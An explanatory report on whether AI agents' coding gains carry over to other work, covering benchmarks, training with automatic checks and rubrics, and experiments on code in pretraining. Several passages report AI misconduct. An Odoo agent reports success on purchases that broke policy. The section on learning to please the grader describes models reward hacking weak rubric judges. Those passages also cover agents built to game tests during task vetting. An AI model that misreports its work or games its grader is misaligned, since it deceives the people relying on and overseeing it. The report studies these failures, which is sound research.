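# Whether software-engineering gains in AI agents transfer to other domains

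## What does it mean to ask whether coding gains transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, sees the result, and chooses again until it judges the task done. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use one of OpenAI's products, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues distinguish agents, which users give jobs with many steps, from chatbots, which reply to users' questions.

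Agents have improved fastest at writing code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores on a well-known bug-fixing test rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of what agents can do, has carried a notice since May 2026 that its software tasks no longer give reliable measurements beyond sixteen hours of human work. Most measures of how much an agent can do unaided use software tasks. The same progress may or may not extend to bookkeeping, legal work or running an office, and people who ask whether coding gains "transfer" often mean different things.

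### Agents, benchmarks and training

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is a program that gives it tools, passes along instructions and runs it in a loop. Some writers say "scaffold" instead, and usage is loose enough that Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify the terms. As Anthropic points out, any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. The harness can matter a great deal. *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, a September 2025 essay from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, compared three coding products running the same Claude model and found wide gaps between them. A coding score can therefore rise because someone wrote a better harness for programmers, and there is no particular reason why that should help an agent with anything else.

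A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark mentioned above, gives the agent a real complaint about open-source software and the code as it was when the complaint was made. The agent solves the task if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so many benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves on a single attempt.

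"Software tasks" here means programming, work in a terminal (the text window where a user types commands), machine-learning engineering and similar work done in code. A task that produces an invoice or a contract counts as office work, even if the agent writes a script to produce it. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also makes them tidy: they are self-contained, their instructions leave little to guess, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. A task's subject and its tidiness are separate properties, and much of the later argument depends on which of them matters.

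Models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and code, and gains most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model acts, through imitation of good examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In software, the score can come from an automatic check such as a test suite, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Training on software could affect other work through either stage, and each effect needs its own evidence. For example, pretraining on millions of programs might teach a model something about orderly reasoning, while post-training on long debugging sessions might teach it to check its own work.

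### Level, rate and cause

The statement that progress in coding agents carries over to insurance work might be about level, rate or cause. It might mean that agents are now as good at handling insurance claims as they are at programming, that they are improving as fast at one as at the other, or that training on software makes them better at handling claims. Only the third meaning, about cause, describes transfer in the strict sense, which is a gain in one domain that comes from training in another.

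An invented example shows how much these can differ. A developer releases a new model every six months. For each release, it pays programmers to write coding exercises and claims handlers to write claims exercises, then trains the model on both. Someone then measures, in human working time, the longest task each model completes half the time. In this example, coding exercises improve only coding, and claims exercises improve only claims handling. The last column gives the result for a model the developer never trains, so nobody in the example sees it.

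| Release | Software | Claims | Claims, if the developer had trained on software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| July | 120 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Next January | 240 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |

Both domains double every six months, but software stays ten times ahead of claims work. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so claims work remains about twenty months behind. In minutes the gap widens from 54 to 216, so it is correct to say either that claims work is keeping pace or that it is falling behind, depending on the measure. Nothing has transferred, because if the developer stopped paying the claims handlers, claims work would stop improving while software continued to improve.

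Agents can improve at similar rates in two domains even when they are much more capable in one of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the tasks agents could manage through a computer's visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than the software and reasoning problems they could manage, yet agents were improving at similar speeds on both. The similar speeds don't show whether gains in one domain caused gains in the other.

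The example does show co-movement, which means that scores in two domains rise together, whatever the reason. A statistician who saw only the second and third columns would find a perfect correlation between coding and claims, and could predict one from the other without error as long as the developer kept paying for training data in both. Scores can also rise together because they share a cause. For example, a larger model with more pretraining might get better at both kinds of work at once, without either kind of training having helped the other.

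*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, describes the same difficulty using two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves performance on one task improves it on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent world in developers' spending on training material for particular industries, but acknowledges that developers might be getting broad generalisation as well.

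The cleanest way to test whether software training causes gains elsewhere would be to start from one model, give one copy software training and another an equal amount of something else, and then test both on claims. Something close to this has been done in the opposite direction. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model trained on 363 tasks such as work with documents, spreadsheets and web research, none of them software engineering. The model then did better on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. To explain the gain, the paper hypothesizes that long tasks of any kind exercise the same routine of setting a goal, acting, and checking the result against it. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports that the developers did only one full training run at that scale, so nobody knows how much the result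 would vary between runs.

This kind of evidence can support a causal claim, but only in the direction tested. Even if office training helps with software, it doesn't follow that software training helps with office work. The two effects could easily differ, for instance if office tasks require every skill that coding requires and also tact.

### Code as the means

The earlier discussion treated coding skill only as a sign or possible source of some wider ability, but an agent can also use it directly to do other work. For example, an agent asked to reconcile two hundred invoices can write a script that does it. People already use coding agents in this way. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers make up about a fifth of the users of Codex, the company's coding agent, and mostly use it to produce things like reports, spreadsheets,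 presentations and contracts.

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested this in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* using a fictional company set up in Odoo, a business system that holds a firm's orders, stock, purchasing and staff records. They gave the agent little more than a command line, a database password and a few examples of how Odoo stores data. One task was to supply forty ergonomic chairs to one customer within seven days and thirty to another within ten, within each customer's budget, while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. The agent had to find out what was in stock, decide what to build or buy, and enter the orders, all by writing and running code. On ten easy scenarios, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored above 80%.

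The agent began to fail when it had more constraints to satisfy. For example, when told to buy only from American vendors, it wrote a filter that searched vendors' names for words like "American" or "Northern", although the database had a country field. The code ran without errors. Odoo returned an error whenever the agent got a field name wrong, but not when a purchase broke company policy, and the agent nearly always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on software encourages this, because in software a script that runs and passes its tests has usually done the job.

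Gains that come this way count as transfer, since training on software causes them. But they extend only to work that can be done with code, and they depend on a harness that lets the agent run it. Without a command line, an agent that relies on scripting for office work should lose most of its office skills, while one that learned something general about planning should lose much less. A high score on an office benchmark is not enough to tell the two agents apart.

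### Three readings of the record

People draw at least three different conclusions about what rising coding scores measure. It helps to test each one on a job where transfer from coding seems unlikely, such as mediating disputes between neighbours. Little of what a good mediator knows is written down, and no program can check whether a settlement was fair or will last.

On one reading, software progress shows general ability. Fixing a fault in a large, unfamiliar program requires working out how the program behaves, following a plan over many steps, and going back when an earlier assumption turns out to be wrong. Very little of that is specific to programming, but the ability is easiest to see in software because software is easy to score. Supporters of this view can point to Epoch AI's finding that benchmarks from different categories had a median rank correlation of 0.68, not far below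 the 0.79 for benchmarks within a category. They can also cite METR, which found no domain, among those it examined, where progress was clearly slower than exponential. Software training need not have caused any of this progress, since a bigger and better pretrained model would be enough. If this reading is right, each generation of models should be steadily better at mediation, perhaps from a low start, even if nobody ever collects a mediator's notes or devises a way to grade a settlement.

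The specialty reading holds that the gains come from conditions that programming has and most work lacks. Haldar's *Coding Agents Are Outliers* argues this forcefully. Programmers have put their whole trade online, including code, reviews, debugging advice and post-mortems. Running a program gives immediate feedback. The people who build the models are also programmers, so they are the first to run into the models' weaknesses and have every reason to fix them. In most other professions, the knowledge that counts is tacit, and experts often cannot put it into words. If this is right, agents will stay poor at mediation until somebody slowly observes mediators, records what they do and trains models on it. Improvement would then depend on the money spent on mediation, and next year's coding scores would be almost useless for predicting it.

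A third view is that agents get good at any task that is clearly specified and easy to check, whatever its subject. That includes software, but also contest mathematics and science questions with known answers, which fell in the same range as software in METR's comparison. One of the researchers behind METR's measurements, writing for METR (2026), notes that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. The check that makes a task easy to benchmark therefore also makes it easy to improve on. On this view, messy work should lag even within software, and METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially under holistic grading. Mediation as a whole would also lag, even with a large archive of transcripts, as long as nobody could say which settlements were good. Parts of the job might still improve quickly, such as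 drafting an agreement that covers every point on the parties' list, because a program can check that.

Progress in mediation can be evidence for or against the general-ability reading, but it can't distinguish between the other two readings, because both predict slow progress there. Telling those two apart would take tasks that have either a large written record or an automatic check, but not both. Literary criticism has an enormous written record and no automatic check, while a scheduling puzzle peculiar to one factory has a good automatic check and almost no written record. The specialty reading predicts that agents will find criticism easier than the puzzle, at least at first, and the checkability reading predicts the opposite.

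People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities need to know whether coding gains transfer, because they rely heavily on software tasks to judge how much an agent could do without human help. METR, for example, gives priority to measurements that bear on autonomy-related AI risks, and its tasks are mostly software. If coding scores reflect general ability, a sharp rise in them is a warning about many kinds of harmful activity, including kinds that nobody has tested. If they reflect a specialty, the same rise may overstate what an agent could do in a laboratory or in a long deception of real people, and evaluators would have to test those activities directly. Coding gains could still be dangerous in that case, because AI research consists largely of software work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a dramatic speed-up if agents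 automate AI research, with years of progress compressed into months. How soon that could happen depends partly on whether coding gains extend to the parts of research that are not coding, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

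## Why did agents improve first at software?

Programming has a large public record of how people do it, cheap automatic tests, and work environments that AI developers can copy and reset. The work is already text, and the people who build AI models also write code. Few other kinds of work have all these advantages. They matter for transfer because AI developers could pay to recreate some of them in other fields but will struggle to recreate others.

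### A public record of the work

Programmers publish their finished programs along with much of the work that led to them. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, each saved change (a commit) comes with a note on its purpose. Larger changes usually go through a pull request, in which the author proposes a change and revises it in response to reviewers' objections until someone accepts it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a public dataset that combines archived source code with pull-request discussions, notebooks and documentation. The dataset holds about 900 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 600 programming languages, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

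Developers now use several times that much code. The AI company Reflection collected 3.6 trillion distinct tokens of code to pretrain its Beam model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It repeated them so that code made up 35% of the pretraining data. On average, it trained the model on its code 2.3 times and on its English web pages 1.5 times.

The history of changes to code is also a large source of training data. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a training set of 74 million commits, where the model is given the programmer's note and the earlier code and has to predict the change. At the chipmaker Nvidia, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues assembled 12.1 million pull requests for *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). These contain between 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens, depending on how much surrounding code each example includes. The equivalent in law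 would be millions of contracts with every draft and every comment from a senior partner. Law firms have files like that, but they are confidential.

More of this record may now add little by itself. Singhal and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 100 billion extra tokens of repositories, pull requests and logs, and a second copy on a similar mixture that included a small share of recordings of agents at work. After identical further training, they tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. The first copy scored less than one point above a model trained without the extra material, and the second scored three points above the first. All of the models had already been trained on a great deal of code, so the experiment can't show that the record was unimportant to begin with. Recordings of agents at work are less plentiful on GitHub than code, so someone has to produce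 them, which requires tasks and environments where agents can attempt them.

### Practice that costs little

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy asks whether an AI system can practise a job. To practise, the system must be able to restart from the same position, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one.

Software meets the first two conditions through containers, which are sealed environments holding a program and everything it needs to run. A developer can make thousands of identical copies and discard each one after use. Reflection's training system ran 110,000 attempts at once and produced more than 100 million in four weeks. By contrast, a company can't repeat a product launch under the same conditions, because customers will already have heard of the product.

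Software also suits a model that reads and writes text, because source code, commands and most error messages are text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the command line as the dominant way to let a text-only model control a computer. A model using the command line doesn't have to interpret a screen or aim a mouse.

AI developers also had strong reasons to work on coding first. Haldar stresses that they use the tools themselves, and Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, adds that coding was already a lucrative use of language models. Some of software's lead may therefore reflect effort and money, which are hard to separate from the technical advantages because those advantages made the effort worthwhile.

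### How a model learns from one repository task

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model using the result of an automatic check as the reward. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe a fairly simple version, which they ran at the data company Surge AI.

Suppose the task is to add a feature to an accounting program. The model receives the program's code and a written request. It doesn't see the twelve hidden tests of the new feature, which all fail on the original code. Another hundred tests cover things the program already does, and these pass at the start and have to keep passing. The model makes eight separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the program. When an attempt ends, the system runs the tests and computes a reward:

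$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all existing-behaviour tests pass}] \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of hidden tests, and $F_j$ is 1 if the attempt passes hidden test $j$ and 0 otherwise. The first factor is 1 if every old test still passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 hidden tests and breaks no old tests scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old test scores 0.

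The training method then compares the eight attempts with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a number called the advantage. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Attempts | New tests passed | Old tests broken | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 of 12 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Three | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.58 |
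| Three | 3 of 12 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| One | 12 of 12 | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.375. The update makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning and commands from the four attempts above that average, and less likely to produce those from the other four. Training excludes tool output from the update, because the model didn't write it, and limits how much any one update can change the model.

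None of the eight attempts fully succeeded. If the reward had been a plain pass or fail, all eight would have scored 0, every advantage would have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing. Mehta and colleagues calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then all eight succeed or all eight fail with probability

$$q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

A pass/fail reward wastes 43% of practice when the model succeeds 10% of the time, almost all of it in groups where every attempt fails. At a 5% success rate, it wastes 66%. The waste is therefore greatest on the hardest tasks. Partial credit recovers much of this practice, but only when someone can break the task into parts and check each one separately.

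Mehta and colleagues trained a model with about one pass through 1,700 tasks, making eight attempts at each. No person had to grade any of the nearly 14,000 attempts. The trained model scored higher on all six software benchmarks they tried.

In software, the public record and the automatic check often come from the same source. An accepted pull request may contain a description of the problem, a working solution and tests for it. Reflection used agents to turn such changes into training tasks. It kept a task only if the tests failed on the old code and passed on the new.

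The tests still needed a lot of work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one agent that looked for reasonable solutions the tests would wrongly reject, and another that tried to get incomplete solutions past them. Reflection also had to strip each copy of the code of later changes, because a model could otherwise find the answer in them.

### Memos and marketing plans

Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. It helps if people agree on what a good answer is, and if checks take seconds, can run many at a time, track quality closely, and allow answers to be ranked.

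The legal memo does badly on most of these criteria. Two good lawyers may disagree about its conclusion, and a partner may need an hour to check the reasoning and citations. Haldar notes that the quality of legal advice might become clear only when a case ends, years later. Marketing arguably does worse, because a campaign's results arrive after months and also depend on prices, competitors and luck. A company would need eight comparable markets and months of waiting to learn from eight marketing plans the way the model learned from eight attempts at the accounting feature.

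The difference between programming and other fields lies partly in how easily results can be checked, not only in whether there are right answers. Toner gives the example of a chemical synthesis, which either works or doesn't, but testing it takes a laboratory. A poem that has to meet a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, but the constraints are easy to check, so a model could practise the poem far more easily than the synthesis.

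Jason Wei supports the argument by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has since solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to check, so there are few hard-to-check ones for comparison. The way training works supports the argument better, because making thousands of scored attempts gives a model a way to improve that imitating old memos does not.

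Karpathy expects progress on tasks whose results can't be checked to come from imitation, which he considers a weaker method, or from generalisation, which he hopes for. Generalisation from training on code to such tasks would be an example of the transfer this report examines.

Haldar concludes that companies shouldn't expect the approach used for coding agents to work elsewhere. Tacit knowledge is one difficulty, but Haldar also thinks many firms building agents for other professions would do better with a fixed sequence of steps than with an agent that makes its own plans.

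The argument is strongest on the public record, since nobody can go back and write down thirty years of accountants' conversations. It is weaker on verification, because people can build checks. Even in software, people wrote many of the tests in training sets for that purpose. Jason Wei notes that preparation can make a task much easier to verify. For example, a hard mathematics problem takes seconds to mark with an answer key.

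### Building checks for office work

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) provides coded checks for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and communication tools. After an agent finishes, a program checks the application's files, settings or internal data for the required changes. The 1,000 tasks have about seven checks each, and the reward is the share that pass, much like the partial credit in the accounting example. These checks matched human grading more closely than a language model judge did, especially when success depended on details that a screenshot doesn't show.

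Much office work can have something close to a test suite. However, the process for creating these tasks keeps only those whose results a program can inspect. A program could check that a budget spreadsheet contains the right totals and a chart of monthly spending, but judging whether the budget is sensible would need a different kind of grader.

The usual answer is a rubric. For each task, an expert or a model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight, with negative weights for things the work should avoid. A language model then judges whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula, in which $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that it holds:

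$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Legal rubrics typically cover the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutory basis, with penalties for serious errors, as in a grading scheme from *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026). For the lease memo, an invented rubric might give 5 points for the right conclusion, 3 for the governing statute and 2 for the relevant facts, with a penalty of 5 for citing a case that doesn't exist. Avoiding the penalty is in effect worth 5 points, so a sound memo that omits the statute scores 12 out of 15, or 0.80, and a blank page scores 0.33. A memo that gets everything right but invents a case scores 0.67, a high score for a memo that could get a lawyer disciplined. The formula for the accounting task avoids this problem because new work can't make up for breaking an old test. A rubric can have a similar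 rule, but whoever writes it has to foresee which errors should be fatal.

Grading this way also takes more work. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes rubrics with 10 to 40 expert criteria for each task. With eight attempts per task, the judge must reach 80 to 320 verdicts. Human graders would be slower still, and Toner observes that harder tasks need more specialised ones. For office files, a good judge should open the spreadsheet and recalculate the figures. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trained a small model on office-style tasks, found a judge that used tools this way too inefficient for training and used a simpler one.

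### Learning to please the grader

Cheap judges make mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to train models to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong, more expensive one. Three frontier models then regraded the answers, but their grades were not used in training. When the training judge credited a model with meeting a criterion it had previously missed, the researchers checked whether all three frontier models disagreed.

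With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that were bad rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge would give credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a point the answer only hinted at. The training score kept climbing, but the frontier models' scores levelled off. With the strong judge, between 15% and 21% of new credits were bad, and the share didn't rise.

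When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare answers without a rubric, the models preferred the answers from before training, even when the strong judge had supplied the rewards. Training had made the answers more complete by the rubric's standards, but less accurate and less concise. That is a plausible result of rubrics that mostly reward a model for mentioning things.

In a controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus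 lowered it to 36.1.

These experiments used small models, so they are a poor guide to the size of the problem at leading companies. Rubric training can also go well. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* trained a small model on about 900 tasks and found no systematic loss of quality when comparing samples of its answers from before and after, though reading samples is a less demanding test than the panel Mahmoud and colleagues used. In the Scale AI experiment, the model with the strong judge kept improving on an outside health benchmark until the end of training. Rubrics seem able to produce real gains outside code if the judge is good and people keep checking for ways to cheat it. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training. It also describes Rubric Dropout, a method that removes a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model never trains against the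 same list twice.

### What developers now build and buy

Reflection used rubrics when training a large model. For its office tasks, an agent starts from a real professional document and an occupation, then writes a manager's request, supporting files, a model answer and a weighted rubric. After repeated revisions, a separate group of model judges rejected more than half of the tasks. During training, the judge opens the files and checks the calculations. Work that scores above a threshold earns 1, and work that scores below it earns 0. This removes partial credit and brings back some of the silent groups described earlier.

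Before using a task, Reflection gives one agent the rubric and has it look for ways to earn credit without doing the job. One judge then marks the result against the rubric, while another assesses whether it would serve its professional purpose. If the judges disagree, the rubric probably has a gap. Software tasks get similar scrutiny, so the two kinds of work differ more in how much judgement it takes to notice cheating than in whether a model can cheat.

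According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection gathered several million reinforcement learning tasks from public sources, outside vendors and its own automated systems, and kept nearly one million. The company found public tasks useful early on, but they needed extensive filtering. Vendors' tasks were good but expensive. To get enough tasks, the company mostly generated its own.

Reflection also bought training tasks well outside software. Its business-tool tasks covered manufacturing, finance, insurance and law, and its office tasks came mostly from finance and insurance, health care, and professional and technical services. Toner guessed in 2025 that developers would find ways to grade a small proportion of useful work automatically, and that models would then generalise well enough to need only modest, hand-made training sets for much of the rest. Reflection bought insurance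 tasks as well as software ones, much like the invented developer who paid for coding and claims exercises together, so a rise in Beam's insurance scores wouldn't by itself be evidence of transfer.

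## Does training on code improve abilities outside code?

Developers train models on a great deal of code before training them on specific tasks, and many researchers believe that this improves the models' reasoning in general. That would be transfer in the strict sense, and experimenters can test for it by training similar models with and without code. They have mostly found small gains on some kinds of reasoning and losses on factual knowledge, and they disagree about the effect on mathematics.

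### A conjecture about GPT-3

The idea that training on code improves other abilities became popular soon after ChatGPT's release, when Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace the source of its abilities. Their essay, reposted elsewhere as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), focused on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's original GPT-3 could not do this, and a version tuned to follow instructions did it badly. A later version, trained on both text and code, did it well. Fu, Peng and Khot thought this ability was likely "a magical side product of training on code", but acknowledged that there was no hard evidence.

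The models differed in other ways too. Fu and colleagues thought the later one probably wasn't built on the original GPT-3, since its training text was more recent and it could read longer passages.

Later comparisons of released models have the same problem. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the same size. Llama 3 was better at maths and had about twice the share of code in its pretraining data, which the survey treats as confirmation that code improves step-by-step reasoning. But Meta had also improved the rest of the data and trained Llama 3 for longer. Even Llama 2 and Code Llama make a poor comparison, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama was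 trained on more data in total.

### Adding code or replacing text

An early experiment had a similar flaw. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python, then compared it with an existing model trained only on text. Both models had 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size.

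The model trained with code did better on four tests unrelated to programming. It scored 36.1% against 32.2% on analogies and 28.7% against 27.0% on Chinese legal exam questions. The gain on science questions was 0.1 points. On logic it scored 40.9% against 36.4%, but the difference may be a single question, since nine and eight correct answers out of 22 would give those scores. Ma and colleagues also tried adding code only during supervised fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns from example instructions and answers. Legal scores rose by a point, while science and analogy scores fell.

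Petty and colleagues report that the model pretrained with code saw about 42 billion tokens, while the text-only model saw 26.5 billion. Some of the gain could therefore have come from training on more tokens, whether or not they were code.

An experimenter can either add code to a fixed amount of text or replace some of the text with code, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a model trained on 100 billion tokens of text scores 60 on some test, and 25 billion tokens of code are worth two points. Adding the code would raise the score to 62, while adding the same amount of text would raise it to 61. If removing a quarter of the original text would lower the score by three points, replacing that text with the code would give a score of 59.

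| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens of text | 60 |
| 75 billion of text, 25 billion of code | 59 |
| 100 billion of text, 25 billion of code | 62 |
| 125 billion of text | 61 |

Replacing text with code lowers the score by one point and adding code raises it by two, even though code is equally useful in both mixtures. A developer with a fixed training budget can use replacement to test whether code is worth its share of the mixture. Addition tests whether code teaches the model anything useful, but it needs the control in the last row, because extra text alone would have raised the score by one point.

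Petty and colleagues ran both designs, with that control, on models of 374 million parameters. When they replaced text, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and between 0% and 90% of them were code. When they added code, every model saw 132 billion tokens of text, and the total grew with the share of code, $m$:

$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m}$$

At 50% code, the most they tried in this design, the model trained on twice as much data.

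In both designs, code helped with tasks that had formally structured answers. In one test, models translated English sentences into a logical notation. The sentences combined phrases in ways the models hadn't seen in training. On the fitted trend, going from no code to all code would raise accuracy by about 15 points in the replacement design and 17 in the addition design. Code also helped with arithmetic, although in the replacement design the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

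Models trained on more code did worse at general knowledge, at turning active sentences into passive ones, and at working out what a speaker was implying. These losses also appeared when Petty and colleagues added code without removing any text, so a reduction in text can't fully explain them. Across a wide range of multiple-choice tasks, code produced significant gains on the tasks it helped most, but its average effect was not statistically significant.

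Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Cohere used the replacement design with somewhat larger models in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, first released in 2024. They trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares from 0% to 100%. The model with 25% code did best on reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher in relative terms than the model with no code (equivalent to 51.7 instead of 50). At 75% code, reasoning was no worse than with no code, but scores on factual knowledge were 31% lower.

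The order of training made a bigger difference. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a text-only model trained on the same total number of tokens. Aryabumi and colleagues also tested code in the short final phase of pretraining, when developers use more of their best data. When 20% of the data in this phase was code, reasoning scores rose by 3.6% and factual knowledge scores by 10.1%. Without code, reasoning did not improve and factual knowledge rose by 3.1%. Developers may therefore be able to get the benefit of code without losing factual knowledge, if they add the code at the right time.

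The main trends held at 2.8 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, the team couldn't afford to test much larger models but expected them to show the same pattern.

### Conflicting results in 2026

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, used a far larger dataset, about 10 trillion tokens, and found that code made models worse at maths. They trained one model on the full mixture and another with the pure code replaced by more of everything else. The model trained with code scored 14.4% lower on maths in relative terms. They repeated the comparison with four other model designs, including ones with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters, and the models trained with code scored 1.3 to 5.0 points lower.

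The results for individual tests are less consistent. In the main comparison, training on code lowered scores most on hard problems, including a 47% relative drop on olympiad questions. In all four other designs, the model trained with code did better on those questions.

Zhao and colleagues disagree with Aryabumi and colleagues partly because the two teams count different things as code. Zhao and colleagues removed only stand-alone programs, so both of their models were still trained on material that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Aryabumi and colleagues had taken GitHub and the forum network Stack Exchange out of their text data, so their no-code model was trained on much less of this material. Zhao and colleagues argue that mixed material may account for gains that earlier researchers credited to code. That is plausible, but they kept it in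 both models' training data, so their experiment can't show how much it contributes. The two teams also tested different abilities. Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning tests were mostly question answering and sentence completion, not maths.

Results can differ even between closely related tests. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports experiments in which code made up 25% to 45% of the training data. Models of 1 billion parameters trained on more code scored lower on two tests of drawing inferences from sentences and slightly higher on a third. The paper warns that small experiments may not predict results in larger models.

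Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so researchers have tried more variations. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 1,706 Python exercises. All six improved on a set of question-answering tests that included finance, law and medicine, by an average of 0.6 to 2.9 points. Only three improved at coding, and one lost 6.5 points on it, so better programming is unlikely to explain the other gains. Yu and colleagues compared each model with its untuned version, not with a copy tuned on ordinary text, so fine-tuning of any kind might have produced some of the improvement.

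*Not All Code Is Equal* (Twist, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on code with training on text, using models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Code often beat text, but the gains varied a great deal between models and tests, and moderately complex programs usually worked best. In 83% of experiments, code from at least one of five complexity ranges beat a mixture of all five. This is weaker evidence against mixing than it sounds, because if all six training sets were equally good, at least one of the five ranges would still beat the mixture by chance in five out of six experiments, or 83%.

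### Why code might help

Fu and colleagues suggested that models learn from code to connect distant parts of a text. The next word in a sentence usually depends on the words just before it, while a line of code may use a function defined hundreds of lines earlier. They left this idea for others to test, and experiments that vary the share of code can't separate the effect of these long-range connections from the effects of code's other properties.

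Training on code may also teach a model to keep track of a changing situation. The values of a program's variables change as it runs, much as a key in a story might move from a drawer to a coat pocket. Petty and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that models trained on code were better at following such changes. However, the study compared existing models, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the Llama comparisons.

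The evidence is better for a third explanation, that code sets out procedures with an explicit structure. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the solutions to 120,000 programming exercises in different ways, then fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version, in 3,331 experiments. Changes to layout and syntax, such as removing all spaces, generally did more harm than changes to meaning, such as replacing variable names with placeholders or swapping in comments from other programs. The difference was clearest on maths and code.

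On tasks other than code generation, models trained on pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or flowcharts often did as well as models trained on real code, or better. Numbered steps in plain English gave little advantage. Models may therefore benefit from seeing steps and branches laid out visibly, even without a working program. Models trained on code with absurd or misleading comments also remained competitive, so they may have learned regular patterns in the text more than the logic behind them.

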